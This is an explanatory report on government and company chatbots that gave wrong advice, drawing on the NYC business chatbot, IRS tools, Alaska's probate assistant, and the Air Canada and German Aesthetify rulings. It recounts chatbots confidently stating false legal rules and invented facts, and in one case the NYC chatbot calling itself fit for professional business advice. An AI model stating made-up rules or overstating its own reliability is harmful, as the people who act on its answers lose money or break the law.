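# When official chatbots give wrong advice that people rely on

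## What an official chatbot is and why people act on its answers

An official chatbot is an automated assistant that answers questions on behalf of the company or public body that runs it. Companies use them for customer service, and tax offices, benefit agencies and city governments use them to explain rules and procedures. Some of the answers are wrong. New York City's business chatbot told employers they could do things the law forbids, and Air Canada's gave a customer wrong information about a bereavement fare. Someone who acts on such an answer may lose money or break a rule without knowing it.

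Several governments launched or tested official chatbots in 2026. In May, the UK's Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, launched GOV.UK Chat in its phone app (*Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). Singapore was testing a government chatbot in August. Its agencies said it would not replace helplines or officers (CNA, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, 2026). The US federal government launched America.gov on 29 September. The chatbot draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility, but will not offer forms and applications until 2027 (Oberoi, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, 2026). The administration wants it to become the main portal for federal services (Washenko, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, 2026).

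### Official chatbots and general assistants

An official chatbot differs from a general assistant such as ChatGPT because its answers come from the organisation responsible for the matter. The technology can be the same. GOV.UK Chat runs on Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, as the Government Digital Service explained in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Someone who asks Claude directly about childcare support gets an answer from a company with no say over who receives it, while someone who uses GOV.UK Chat gets one from the government that wrote the rules and decides the claims. People who doubt an answer from ChatGPT can still check with the authority, but GOV.UK Chat users have good reason to think they have already done that by asking the chatbot.

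Users do not always know the limits of that authority. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied the chatbot of Atlanta's 311 service (the US number for non-emergency city services). When the chatbot asked "In which city?", every person interviewed for the study typed "Atlanta". They meant the metropolitan area, which contains 140 municipalities, but the chatbot could act for only one of them. A portal such as America.gov has a different problem, because it answers for many agencies and the agency that later decides a claim may not be the office that runs the portal.

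### Three designs and one question

One of the people Zhou and colleagues interviewed asked Atlanta's chatbot how to get a business licence, a procedure the city had recently changed. The answer to such a question depends a good deal on the chatbot's design.

A scripted chatbot gives answers that staff wrote in advance. It picks one by matching keywords, or by leading the user through a menu or a decision tree (a series of fixed questions in which each answer determines the next question). Atlanta's chatbot matched keywords. It returned a link to general information about business licences, without the new procedure or the forms, and the user phoned 311 instead. A decision tree might have asked whether the business was new and what it sold, and then shown a prewritten answer.

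The operator of a scripted chatbot can read every possible answer before the public does. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the federal government on administrative procedure, recommended in *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) that agencies publish the programmed questions and responses in full. But a script can fail to cover what people ask. In March 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the US tax agency, the IRS, typed 53 keywords into one of the agency's scripted chatbots. For 44 of them, the chatbot either failed to recognise the keyword or gave an insufficient response, according to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced raw programming code.

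Scripts can also be plainly wrong. In *Automating Federal Agencies*, the law professors Blank and Osofsky found cases where the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, a decision tree, told taxpayers they could take a deduction they weren't entitled to, and others where it told them they couldn't take one they were entitled to. The tool asks, for instance, whether an expense is necessary for the user's trade, and it accepts only yes or no, even where the law is unsettled.

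A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text. When it answers from memory, it composes a new answer each time. If most of that text describes the old licence procedure, the model will probably describe the old procedure too, in clear and confident prose. Nobody at the city wrote or checked the answer, and the city cannot correct it by editing a web page.

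Retrieval is meant to fix this: the system looks up documents and gives them to the language model, so that its answer rests on them. The Government Digital Service described its own version in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In a city that copied that design, the licence question would go through roughly these steps:

1. Before anyone asks anything, the operator filters its pages to favour authoritative and current ones, and splits them into sections that keep their headings. A leftover page on the old licence procedure should drop out here.
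2. When the question arrives, one filter blocks inappropriate requests. A router, itself a language model, then decides whether the message is a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the published guidance can answer. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it.
3. A search compares the meaning of the question with the meaning of each section, so that "permit to open a shop" can find a page headed "business licence". A second ranking moves current and relevant types of document up the list.
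4. The model receives the best sections together with the question, and an instruction to use only that guidance and cite it. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model gives a partial answer.
5. Another filter checks the draft, and the user receives it with links to the pages behind it.

The answer can still be wrong. If the old page gets through the first step and ranks above the new one, the model will summarise the wrong page accurately, and the link will seem to confirm the answer.

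How much retrieval helps therefore depends on the search. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in the US, Canada and Australia. A single retrieval before answering raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point over memory alone. Letting the models run up to three rounds of their own searches raised it by ten points. Even then, they averaged 56.7% on local questions and 65.6% on federal ones. In 72.1% of the errors, the model had either skipped the search or failed to find the right page. When given that page, the models corrected more than 95% of their mistakes.

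These were general models that searched the web, and newer models have since replaced some of them. An operator who chooses which pages its chatbot searches has an easier job, so the percentages do not apply to a system like GOV.UK Chat, though it probably has the same weak point.

### Why people rely on the answers

Reliance means acting on a statement because one believes it. Much of people's belief in an official chatbot comes from the name on it. The Government Digital Service reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that some users dismissed the risk of error because of the credibility and duty of care they associated with GOV.UK. In later tests, described in *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), some users thought the answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. Others thought they would spot any mistake themselves. It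 is fairly sensible to trust GOV.UK's own pages this way, but the chatbot's answers are a model's rewriting of those pages, which can introduce errors.

The designers responded with a series of timed messages that explain the risk to each new user. Afterwards, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot's answers could be inaccurate. That is a decent result for a warning, but about a fifth of participants still did not understand this.

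Replies also seem to fit the person asking. ACUS warned that automated guidance may carry an especially high risk of reliance that the agency does not intend. Users often enter specific facts about themselves and may assume, perhaps wrongly, that the reply takes all of them into account. If the licence applicant mentions that she will sell food from a van at weekends, and the chatbot replies with the general procedure for shops, she will probably read it as the procedure for food vans. If she had read the same words on a web page, she would have had to work out whether they applied to her.

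Operators do not always discourage people from treating a chatbot's answers as advice. The UK government's register entry, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, promises "quick, personalised answers", while the Government Digital Service says the chatbot does not attempt to provide advice. Few users will notice the difference between a personalised answer and advice.

Other people would rather ask a human but cannot reach one. About 25 million calls to the US Social Security Administration ended without service in the fiscal year to September 2025, according to SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general. Callers who stayed on the line for an employee instead of taking a callback waited an average of 1 hour and 40 minutes in January 2025 and 19 minutes in September. KFF Health News described a man who called on his son's behalf to ask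 how to avoid overpayments that the government might later demand back. A chatbot answered and kept giving canned answers to generic questions until it malfunctioned and he got through to an agent. The IRS has a stated goal of moving people off the phone, and TIGTA noted that the agency uses chat to direct taxpayers to online and self-help tools instead of its toll-free line. The IRS also lost about a quarter of its staff between January and May 2025.

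Atlanta makes a useful contrast. Residents there could still phone 311, and the chatbot handled only 2.58% of requests in 2024. The licence applicant went back to the phone because the chatbot's answer was obviously no use. An outdated procedure in fluent prose would have given no such signal. The move from scripts to language models therefore probably reduces the number of dead ends while adding wrong answers that look complete. (The Atlanta evidence is thin on this point: 16 interviews, mostly with people already interested in civic matters, and 144 survey comments.)

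There is less direct evidence that people act on chatbot answers than that they trust them. The closest evidence comes from the GOV.UK Chat pilots, where participants told the Government Digital Service that answers helped them decide what to do next and saved some of them a call to a department. People who don't call miss a chance to find out that the answer was wrong.

### How much public bodies use them

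Liu and colleagues put the total for the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at over 70 million interactions. They don't break this down by agency, but figures in two of their three sources account for most of it. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that IRS bots handled over 5 million sessions in the 2024 tax filing season and nearly 25 million in the 2025 season, about 30 million in all. The Social Security Administration's inspector general (SSA OIG) found that automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal year 2025, up from about 300,000 a month the year before, which makes about 38 million over the two years.

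The sum is roughly 68 million. The remainder would have to come from the third source, a paper on a CDC chatbot in use between 2022 and 2024. (An earlier CDC tool, the Coronavirus Self-Checker, had over 16 million conversations in 2020 and 2021, as Shah, Oyegun and colleagues found in *Engagement With the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Coronavirus Self-Checker*, but that is a separate system.)

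The total is plausible, but "chatbot" is a loose word for what it counts. Of the 13 IRS bots, 11 were voice bots. The Social Security figure covers all automated service on the national phone line, including menu requests such as those for replacement Medicare cards, and the chatbot on that line answers a set list of 74 frequent questions. Many of these users probably got prewritten answers, and we can learn very little from the total about how people treat a language model's prose. The volume is still large. IRS employees answered more than 28 million calls in fiscal year 2025, according to TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), and the bots came close to that number in one filing season.

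Where usage counts exist, public chatbots built on language models still get much less use. GOV.UK Chat received more than 15,000 questions from some 7,800 people in its first seven weeks. Its accuracy in the pilots was 90%, by a strict standard that often counts incomplete answers as inaccurate, and the Government Digital Service reports the same performance since. At that rate, well over a thousand of those questions probably got a wrong or incomplete answer.

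### The two questions a wrong answer raises

Suppose the licence applicant follows the old procedure, the city rejects her application, and her shop opens a month late with the rent already due. Her reliance was detrimental because she acted on the answer and ended up worse off. Whether she or the city should bear that month's rent depends on exactly what the chatbot told her, whether a sensible person would have checked, and what the law requires of the operator, which differs between a company and a public body.

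The other question is how the chatbot should have answered. It could have stated the procedure plainly, stated it with a hedge (wording that tells the user how sure the answer is or what it depends on), declined to answer, or passed her to a member of staff. The best choice depends on how often the chatbot gets such questions right and how much harm a mistake does, compared with the burden of sending everyone to the phone.

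Whether an operator owes someone compensation is a separate question from whether its chatbot is good. A city may owe the applicant nothing even though it ran a bad chatbot, and a company may have to pay for a good chatbot's rare mistake. The two questions also require different evidence. A claim for the rent depends on one conversation, so the transcript matters most. Judging the design requires looking at a large number of conversations, including those where nobody complained.

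## New York City's business chatbot and how official answers go wrong

New York City ran a chatbot for business owners from autumn 2023 until early 2026. Journalists, lawyers and city auditors tested it and kept finding wrong answers, many about basic legal duties. The chatbot's answers are well documented, but there is very little evidence of what people did after receiving them.

### Launch and first tests

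Mayor Eric Adams presented the chatbot on 16 October 2023 as part of MyCity, a new portal for city services. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) promised business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including advice on avoiding violations and fines. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. According to Our Time Press, Adams said the city was limiting the chatbot to sources the city knew to be accurate, so that users would get correct information.

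The city also called the chatbot a pilot in its beta phase, an unfinished version that the public helps to test. On the chatbot's page, the city described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", but warned in a small note that it might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. The city suggested checking answers against the links provided, but many answers came without links.

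The first published tests appeared on 29 March 2024 in The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. Reporters at this technology newsroom asked questions that a landlord or restaurant owner might well ask, and the chatbot got many of them wrong, in English and in other languages. The following week Allen, in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, reported for Reuters that it also gave an old figure for the minimum wage. Four of the wrong answers look like this beside the rules they contradicted:

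| The chatbot's answer | The rule in New York City | Who loses if a business follows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Employers may take a cut of workers' tips | They may not, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage | Waiters and other tipped staff |
| Landlords need not accept tenants with housing vouchers (a rent subsidy) | Landlords may not discriminate by source of income, except in some small buildings where they or their family live | Tenants who pay with vouchers |
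| A restaurant or shop may refuse cash | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it | Customers without a bank account |
| The minimum wage is $15 an hour | It rose to $16 in 2024 | The lowest-paid workers, by about $2,000 a year for a full-time job |

Quartz pointed out that the voucher answer contradicted the city's website, which states that this kind of discrimination has been illegal since 2008. Either that page was not among the 2,000 the chatbot drew on, or the chatbot failed to use it.

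The people in the right-hand column may never have used the chatbot. A business owner who followed its answers could also face fines, back pay or a lawsuit, but only if someone noticed the violation. Until then, the owner would save on wages or keep part of the tips, and people rarely double-check an answer that suits them. The law of reliance doesn't help the workers much, because it protects the person who acted on the statement, in this case the employer. A waiter who loses her tips has only the claim against her employer that she would have had without the chatbot.

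Other people soon found more errors. When Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, tested the chatbot, it told her that a landlord could lock out a tenant and that the city had no limits on rent. In fact, a landlord may not lock out anyone who has lived in a home for 30 days, and many of the city's flats are rent-stabilised. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported for the Associated Press that the chatbot said an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said a restaurant could serve customers cheese that a rat had bitten, and advised the restaurant to assess the damage and inform the customers.

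The chatbot's answers also varied. One Markup reporter got the correct answer about vouchers, but ten of the newsroom's staff each asked the same question and all got the wrong answer. A city employee who tested the question only once could have gotten the correct answer and missed the problem.

### Whether anyone acted on the answers

Neither the 2024 press reports nor the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) identified a business that had acted on a wrong answer. The Markup wrote that it was hard to know whether anyone had.

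The closest thing to users' accounts comes from Andrew Rigie, who runs the NYC Hospitality Alliance, a trade group for restaurants and bars. One business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies, and he told Reuters he had heard from others who were perplexed by the answers. These owners had noticed a problem, so they are not examples of people the chatbot misled, but they did lose some time. Rigie said a tool defeats its purpose if the owner has to go back to a lawyer to check its answers.

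This is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. An employer who had taken tips on the chatbot's advice would have no reason to announce it, and the staff would not know the chatbot was involved. The city's records could not have shown whether this happened either. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told the council in September 2024 that his office logged questions and the accuracy of answers but nothing that identified users, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). The city could in principle have counted the people who got the wrong answer about tips, but it could not have contacted them to correct it.

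However, the number of people affected was probably small. The Comptroller's auditors found that users asked the chatbot about 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or roughly 35 a day, and many of those questions probably did not concern legal duties.

### The dispute over leaving it online

Adams accepted that the chatbot was wrong in some areas and kept it running. He argued that new technology has to be used in a real environment before anyone can fix its problems, and that only fearful people abandon a tool because it doesn't yet work as they want. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that his chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved over time. The city's technology office said the chatbot had already given thousands of people timely, accurate answers.

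This argument has some merit, because staff cannot foresee everything the public will type. The auditors later found that "NYC" and "nyc" could produce different answers, and that a question about summer camps failed with the words "kid 5 year old" but worked with "5 year old kid". Few testers would think to try these variations. And if most answers were right, taking the chatbot down would have deprived users of some useful information.

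Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible" and said the city was releasing unproven software without oversight. Jevin West, of the University of Washington, told the Associated Press that the stakes are especially high in the public sector because people place a different level of trust in government. Kevin Kim, the commissioner of the city's Department of Small Business Services, had made a similar point at a panel in March 2024, when he brought up Air Canada's trouble with its chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government."

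The critics had the better case, at least for questions about what the law allows. The Markup and Reuters found errors on basic questions, such as the minimum wage, that any test of a chatbot for employers should cover. Wrong legal advice can also take much longer to discover than the bad directions in the MapQuest comparison. A driver finds out within the hour, but an employer who underpays staff may not find out until a lawyer's letter arrives years later. Users who don't know the law can't report wrong answers, so public use reveals fewer of the chatbot's legal errors than Adams suggested. The city could have kept the chatbot for finding the right web page and stopped it from answering legal questions until it had passed a proper test.

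### Two more years in beta

Within days of The Markup's story, the city rewrote the notice on the page to call the chatbot "a beta product" and warn users to double-check its answers and not treat them as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it said yes. The city also corrected some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

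In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot again, adding material from its 311 service. By that summer the chatbot was often failing to answer. The city's technology office reviewed 48 questions that it should have answered and found that it had left 23 unanswered, including one about who the mayor was. When the auditors asked whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from the property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information on that. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. Refusing a question does less damage than telling landlords to turn away voucher holders, so this was some improvement. But users could not tell whether a refusal meant that the city had no guidance or that they should try again.

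The office told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, which the auditors disputed. Other findings are more relevant to the promise to improve the chatbot while it was in use. The office had no plans to take it out of beta. When the auditors recommended structured tests for wrong and inconsistent answers, the office replied that it already ran them, but it supplied only a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

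User ratings were not a reliable measure of the chatbot's accuracy. Only 70 people rated an answer in July and August 2025, and 50 of the ratings were negative. Annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating, so the true share of bad answers may have been lower. Ratings can also miss the worst errors, because an owner who is wrongly told that he can keep some of his workers' tips may well be pleased and click "thumbs up".

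In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a way to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. Its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The full cost is unclear, partly because the city's master agreement with Microsoft is not public, as the research group AI Now Institute (2024) told the council. Mamdani acknowledged that the saving was tiny beside a $12 billion budget gap.

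By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that its beta test had ended. A member of Mamdani's transition team who had seen the press reports had suggested cutting it. The reporting led to the removal, but only after 22 months and a change of mayor. In October 2026 the new administration proposed a rule that would require companies with automated customer service to offer customers a person and avoid incorrect responses (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

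### A scripted tool makes different mistakes

Los Angeles avoided New York's problem by closely curating the content its chatbots could use and by not using a language model, its chief information officer told the Associated Press. A scripted chatbot probably wouldn't have approved serving the rat-bitten cheese, because someone would have had to write that answer. But scripted answers can still misstate the law, as those from the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant have done.

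Blank and Osofsky (2023) give the example of a car salesman who wants an MBA so that he can move into management. He uses the tool to find out whether he can deduct the cost. One of its questions is whether the degree is necessary to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade or his employer. He answers no, because the dealership does not formally require one, and after a few more questions the tool tells him that the cost is deductible. The IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others, so a careful adviser would say that it depends. The tool gives an unqualified yes without asking why he wants the degree.

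*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) discusses a later version of this example, in which the tool gives its main answer and then adds that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses at all. That sentence overrides the main answer, and a reader in a hurry could easily miss it.

The opposite mistake can happen to a student with a swimming scholarship. She has to state what portion of the money was payment for services she had to perform. Her award letter requires her to stay eligible for swim meets and perhaps to help with fundraising, so she chooses "All". The tool's answer is then that she should count the scholarship as income, which may be wrong. She had to make a legal judgement to answer a question that looks factual.

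In another case the tool denied a deduction for a home health aide to someone who arguably qualified because of unusual circumstances. Blank and Osofsky suspect that the IRS preferred answers that are right for most taxpayers, even if wrong for some. That choice is defensible for a leaflet but harder to defend in a tool that first asks people about their situation.

Here the user bears the loss. If the answer is too generous, she may owe tax, interest and perhaps a penalty after an audit, and whether she could use the tool's advice as a defense is a separate legal question. If the answer is too strict, she pays too much and probably never finds out.

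Unlike New York's chatbot, a decision tree can be checked in full before release, and a tax lawyer could find the MBA problem by reading the tree once. Agencies have made little use of this advantage. Blank and Osofsky found that agencies tended to judge their automated tools by user satisfaction surveys and did not always involve lawyers in developing or assessing the guidance.

### Alaska's probate assistant

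Alaska's court system used a language model but was far more cautious than New York. Its chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. According to Thomson Reuters, the chatbot retrieves information from the court's own material, and the court developed it with the legal technology company LawDroid. The project was meant to take three months but took more than 15, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026).

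Checking the answers took up much of that time. AVA was supposed to use only the court's documents, but when testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, though the state has none. The team wrote 91 test questions but cut the list to 16 because running and evaluating them all took staff too long. The shorter list included questions AVA had got wrong before, complicated questions and common ones. It can show whether a known mistake has come back, but it leaves most of probate law untested.

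Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said that with other technology projects she would release a basic version and improve it later, which is roughly what Adams did. She thought AVA needed a higher standard, because a person who acted on a wrong answer could seriously damage a family or an estate. She had wanted AVA to replicate the help that court staff give, but dropped that aim because its answers were not accurate or complete enough.

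The court released AVA in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). It covers only Alaskan probate, and each answer links to the pages behind it. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page still warns that AVA may make mistakes and asks users to check its answers. The court keeps transcripts and may let outside organisations audit them, so it should be able to find out what AVA has told people. The delay took a lot of staff time, but it let testers discover AVA's reference to a nonexistent law school before any bereaved family saw it.

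### Four kinds of error

The wrong answers in these cases fall into four rough groups, sorted by how each answer was wrong rather than by cause, because the causes are partly guesswork. Neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered Reuters's questions about what had gone wrong in New York.

- Outdated source: The $15 minimum wage was correct when Adams launched the chatbot in October 2023 and wrong less than three months later. Entrepreneur found a similar error about card surcharges, where the law had changed in February 2024. Blank and Osofsky propose that agencies flag recent changes and show the date from which a rule applies, according to UNC School of Law (2026).

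- Wrong jurisdiction: In many parts of the United States a landlord may refuse housing vouchers, so New York's answer would have been right somewhere else. A model trained on text from the whole country will probably fall back on the general rule if the search does not turn up the local one. The cashless answer may belong here too, since no federal law makes shops take cash, but it could equally have come from a source older than the city's 2020 law.

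- Oversimplified rule: The tax assistant's answer on the MBA left out the circumstances that decide such cases. Emma, the US immigration service's chatbot, did something similar when Blank and Osofsky asked whether a permanent resident could leave the country for eight months. It replied that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status. It did not mention that an absence of that length can interrupt the continuous residence a person needs for citizenship.

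- Invented rule: No food regulation lets a restaurant serve rat-bitten cheese as long as it tells the customers. Alaska's law school is the same kind of failure, with a made-up fact in place of a made-up rule. These errors should be the easiest to catch automatically, because a check of the draft against the retrieved pages will find nothing to support them.

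## Judging a claim against a company: the Air Canada ruling

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay a customer C$812.02 because the airline's chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement fares. The ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), does not bind other courts, but it is a good place to start when judging a similar claim because the tribunal worked through each element of negligent misrepresentation. This is a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relied on it and to whom the speaker owed a duty of care.

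### What Air Canada told the customer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied, in a message Moffatt kept as a screenshot, that customers who had to leave immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

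The chatbot gave the wrong rule, but the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to the correct one. On the linked page, headed "Bereavement travel", the airline stated that the policy did not apply to requests made after the customer had completed the journey.

Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day to ask how large the discount would be, and later told the tribunal that an agent had quoted a reduced fare of about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the agent said anything about claiming the discount afterwards. Moffatt booked the outbound flight on 11 November and the return flight on 16 November, both at full price, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November.

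Air Canada refused. After Moffatt sent the screenshot in February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

The tribunal did not discuss one helpful detail in these dates. Moffatt applied the day before the return flight, when that journey had not even begun. On the wording the tribunal quoted, Air Canada's own policy may have allowed a discount on that ticket, whatever the chatbot had said. (The tribunal quoted only part of the page, so another condition may have ruled this out.)

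### The five elements

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, did not name a legal claim. The tribunal treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation and took the test from a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. The customer had to show that each element was more likely than not:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. The tribunal based this on their relationship as service provider and consumer. Most customers who use a company's own chatbot should pass this step easily. It would be harder for a stranger who acted on a screenshot that someone else had posted online.
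2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's web page contradicted the chatbot, and its employee had conceded the point.
3. Air Canada made the statement negligently. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt had trusted the answer and had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
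5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt said they would not have flown at the last minute at full price. The tribunal believed this because it fitted what Moffatt had done, which was to look into the fares before booking and then pursue the refund persistently.

The finding of negligence is the least supported part of the ruling. Careful companies also make mistakes, so a wrong answer does not prove carelessness, and the tribunal knew nothing about how Air Canada had built, tested or updated its chatbot. In effect, it inferred carelessness from an unexplained error about the airline's own policy. That seems fair when the company holds all the records and produces none. A company that could show proper testing would have a better defence.

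### Why Air Canada's two main arguments failed

According to the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this would in effect make the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the submission "remarkable". The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's summary, though it is often reported as Air Canada's own argument. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chat.

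The airline's own argument was no better than the summary of it. Companies are routinely responsible for what their employees tell customers at work, so comparing the chatbot to an employee would help the customer's case.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal answered that the airline had not explained why that page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

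This reasoning is convincing about how people read. A link on the words "bereavement fares" looks like further reading, and someone booking a flight on the day of a death has little reason to open it when a clear answer is already on the screen. The reasoning is less convincing as a general rule, because the answer linked to the correct information and many people would expect a policy page to be more reliable than a chat message. In many legal systems, a court could find the reliance reasonable and still reduce the damages because the customer was partly at fault. The tribunal did not consider this, and probably had no need to with so little money at stake.

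### How the tribunal calculated the damages

The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Moffatt had claimed $880, treating $380 as the full price of each reduced ticket. The tribunal decided that taxes and airport charges would have been added to that price, so it awarded less.

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Tribunal's total |
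|---|---|---|---|
| Price Moffatt paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,630.36 |
| Price with the bereavement fare | $474.23 | $505.25 | $979.48 |
| Damages | | | $650.88 |

Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the order to $812.02.

Two arithmetic errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20. The two prices in the first row add up to $1,640.36. The tribunal's own components for the reduced outbound ticket (a $380 fare, $62.12 in charges and $22.11 in tax) add up to $464.23. With both errors corrected, the damages would have been $670.88.

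The only evidence for the $380 fare was Moffatt's account of the phone call. Air Canada knew its own fares but offered no other figure, so the tribunal inferred that it had no figure that would help its case. The airline also wanted credit for a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture. The tribunal refused because Moffatt said they had not accepted the coupon and the airline could not show otherwise.

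The award is in some tension with the finding that Moffatt would not have flown at full price. If Moffatt had stayed at home, he would have saved the whole cost of the tickets and missed the trip. The tribunal instead awarded the discount that the chatbot had described, which looks more like compensation for a broken promise. The award is still defensible in negligence, because if the chatbot had correctly said that customers must apply before they travel, Moffatt would very probably have done so and paid the lower fare.

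The difference would matter more if Air Canada had no bereavement fares at all and the chatbot had invented the discount. A correct answer could not have made the flights cheaper, so a customer who would have flown anyway would have lost nothing by believing the chatbot. A negligence claim would then be worth little or nothing, while a breach of contract claim might still be worth the full discount.

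### How much weight the ruling can bear

The tribunal exists to settle small disputes quickly and cheaply. It decided the case on written submissions alone, and it can accept evidence that a court would exclude. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to an email list for legal academics, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially".

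An employee represented the airline. Daly (2024), replying under the same title, pointed out that parties before this tribunal generally may not use lawyers, so this does not necessarily mean that Air Canada failed to take the claim seriously. Another participant, Barry Allan of the University of Otago, wondered whether the airline had borrowed its argument from defamation cases in which courts held that Google was not responsible for search results. If so, the comparison was poor, because a search engine lists what other people have written, whereas this chatbot was describing Air Canada's own fares.

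The airline also relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its terms for carrying passengers. It described the terms it claimed the tariff contained but did not submit them, and the tribunal held that a sophisticated litigant should know to do so. The contract defence therefore failed for lack of evidence, and whether such a term could have protected the airline remains open. Kelvin Low, a private-law scholar who agreed with the tribunal about the chatbot, asked in the same exchange what the missing terms were and whether they would survive scrutiny if used against a consumer.

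No one established what kind of chatbot Air Canada used. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* suggests that it may have been rule-based, in which case the cause could have been a wrong or outdated script. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), a paper on testing AI answers, treats the chatbot as a system with retrieval because it gave both an answer and a link, but acknowledges that the technical details are unavailable. A script seems more likely, because the conversation took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and staff can easily put a link in a prewritten answer. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a tribunal would treat a language model that made up a rule.

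Some advice based on the ruling goes further than the ruling itself. McMillan tells companies they can be liable for anything their chatbot says. The tribunal made Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, but a customer must still prove carelessness, reasonable reliance and loss.

Even a better-prepared Air Canada would probably have lost on negligence. Whether a bereavement fare can be claimed after an urgent flight is an obvious question for a customer to ask, and testing the chatbot on it would have shown that the answer contradicted the policy. The airline would have had a better chance with an argument based on its tariff.

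### Later rulings

In the closest later case, the German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify over its website chatbot and won in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on 12 May 2026. When asked whether the two doctors who run the company, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the chatbot also gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist.

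Aesthetify offered the kind of explanation that Air Canada had not. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that the firm had trained it only on the company's web pages and FAQs, which contained no false claims about the two men. It said nobody could have foreseen the error. The court held the company responsible anyway, because it had put the chatbot into operation and had enough control over it. The company had shown that control after the complaint, when it stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter.

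German law on misleading business practices did not require the association to prove carelessness, but the court added that Aesthetify would also have failed a test of reasonable care. Patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the fix was so easy that the company could have made it before launch. This account of carelessness is more useful than the Canadian tribunal's because operators can learn from it to check the questions that customers are sure to ask and that matter to their decision.

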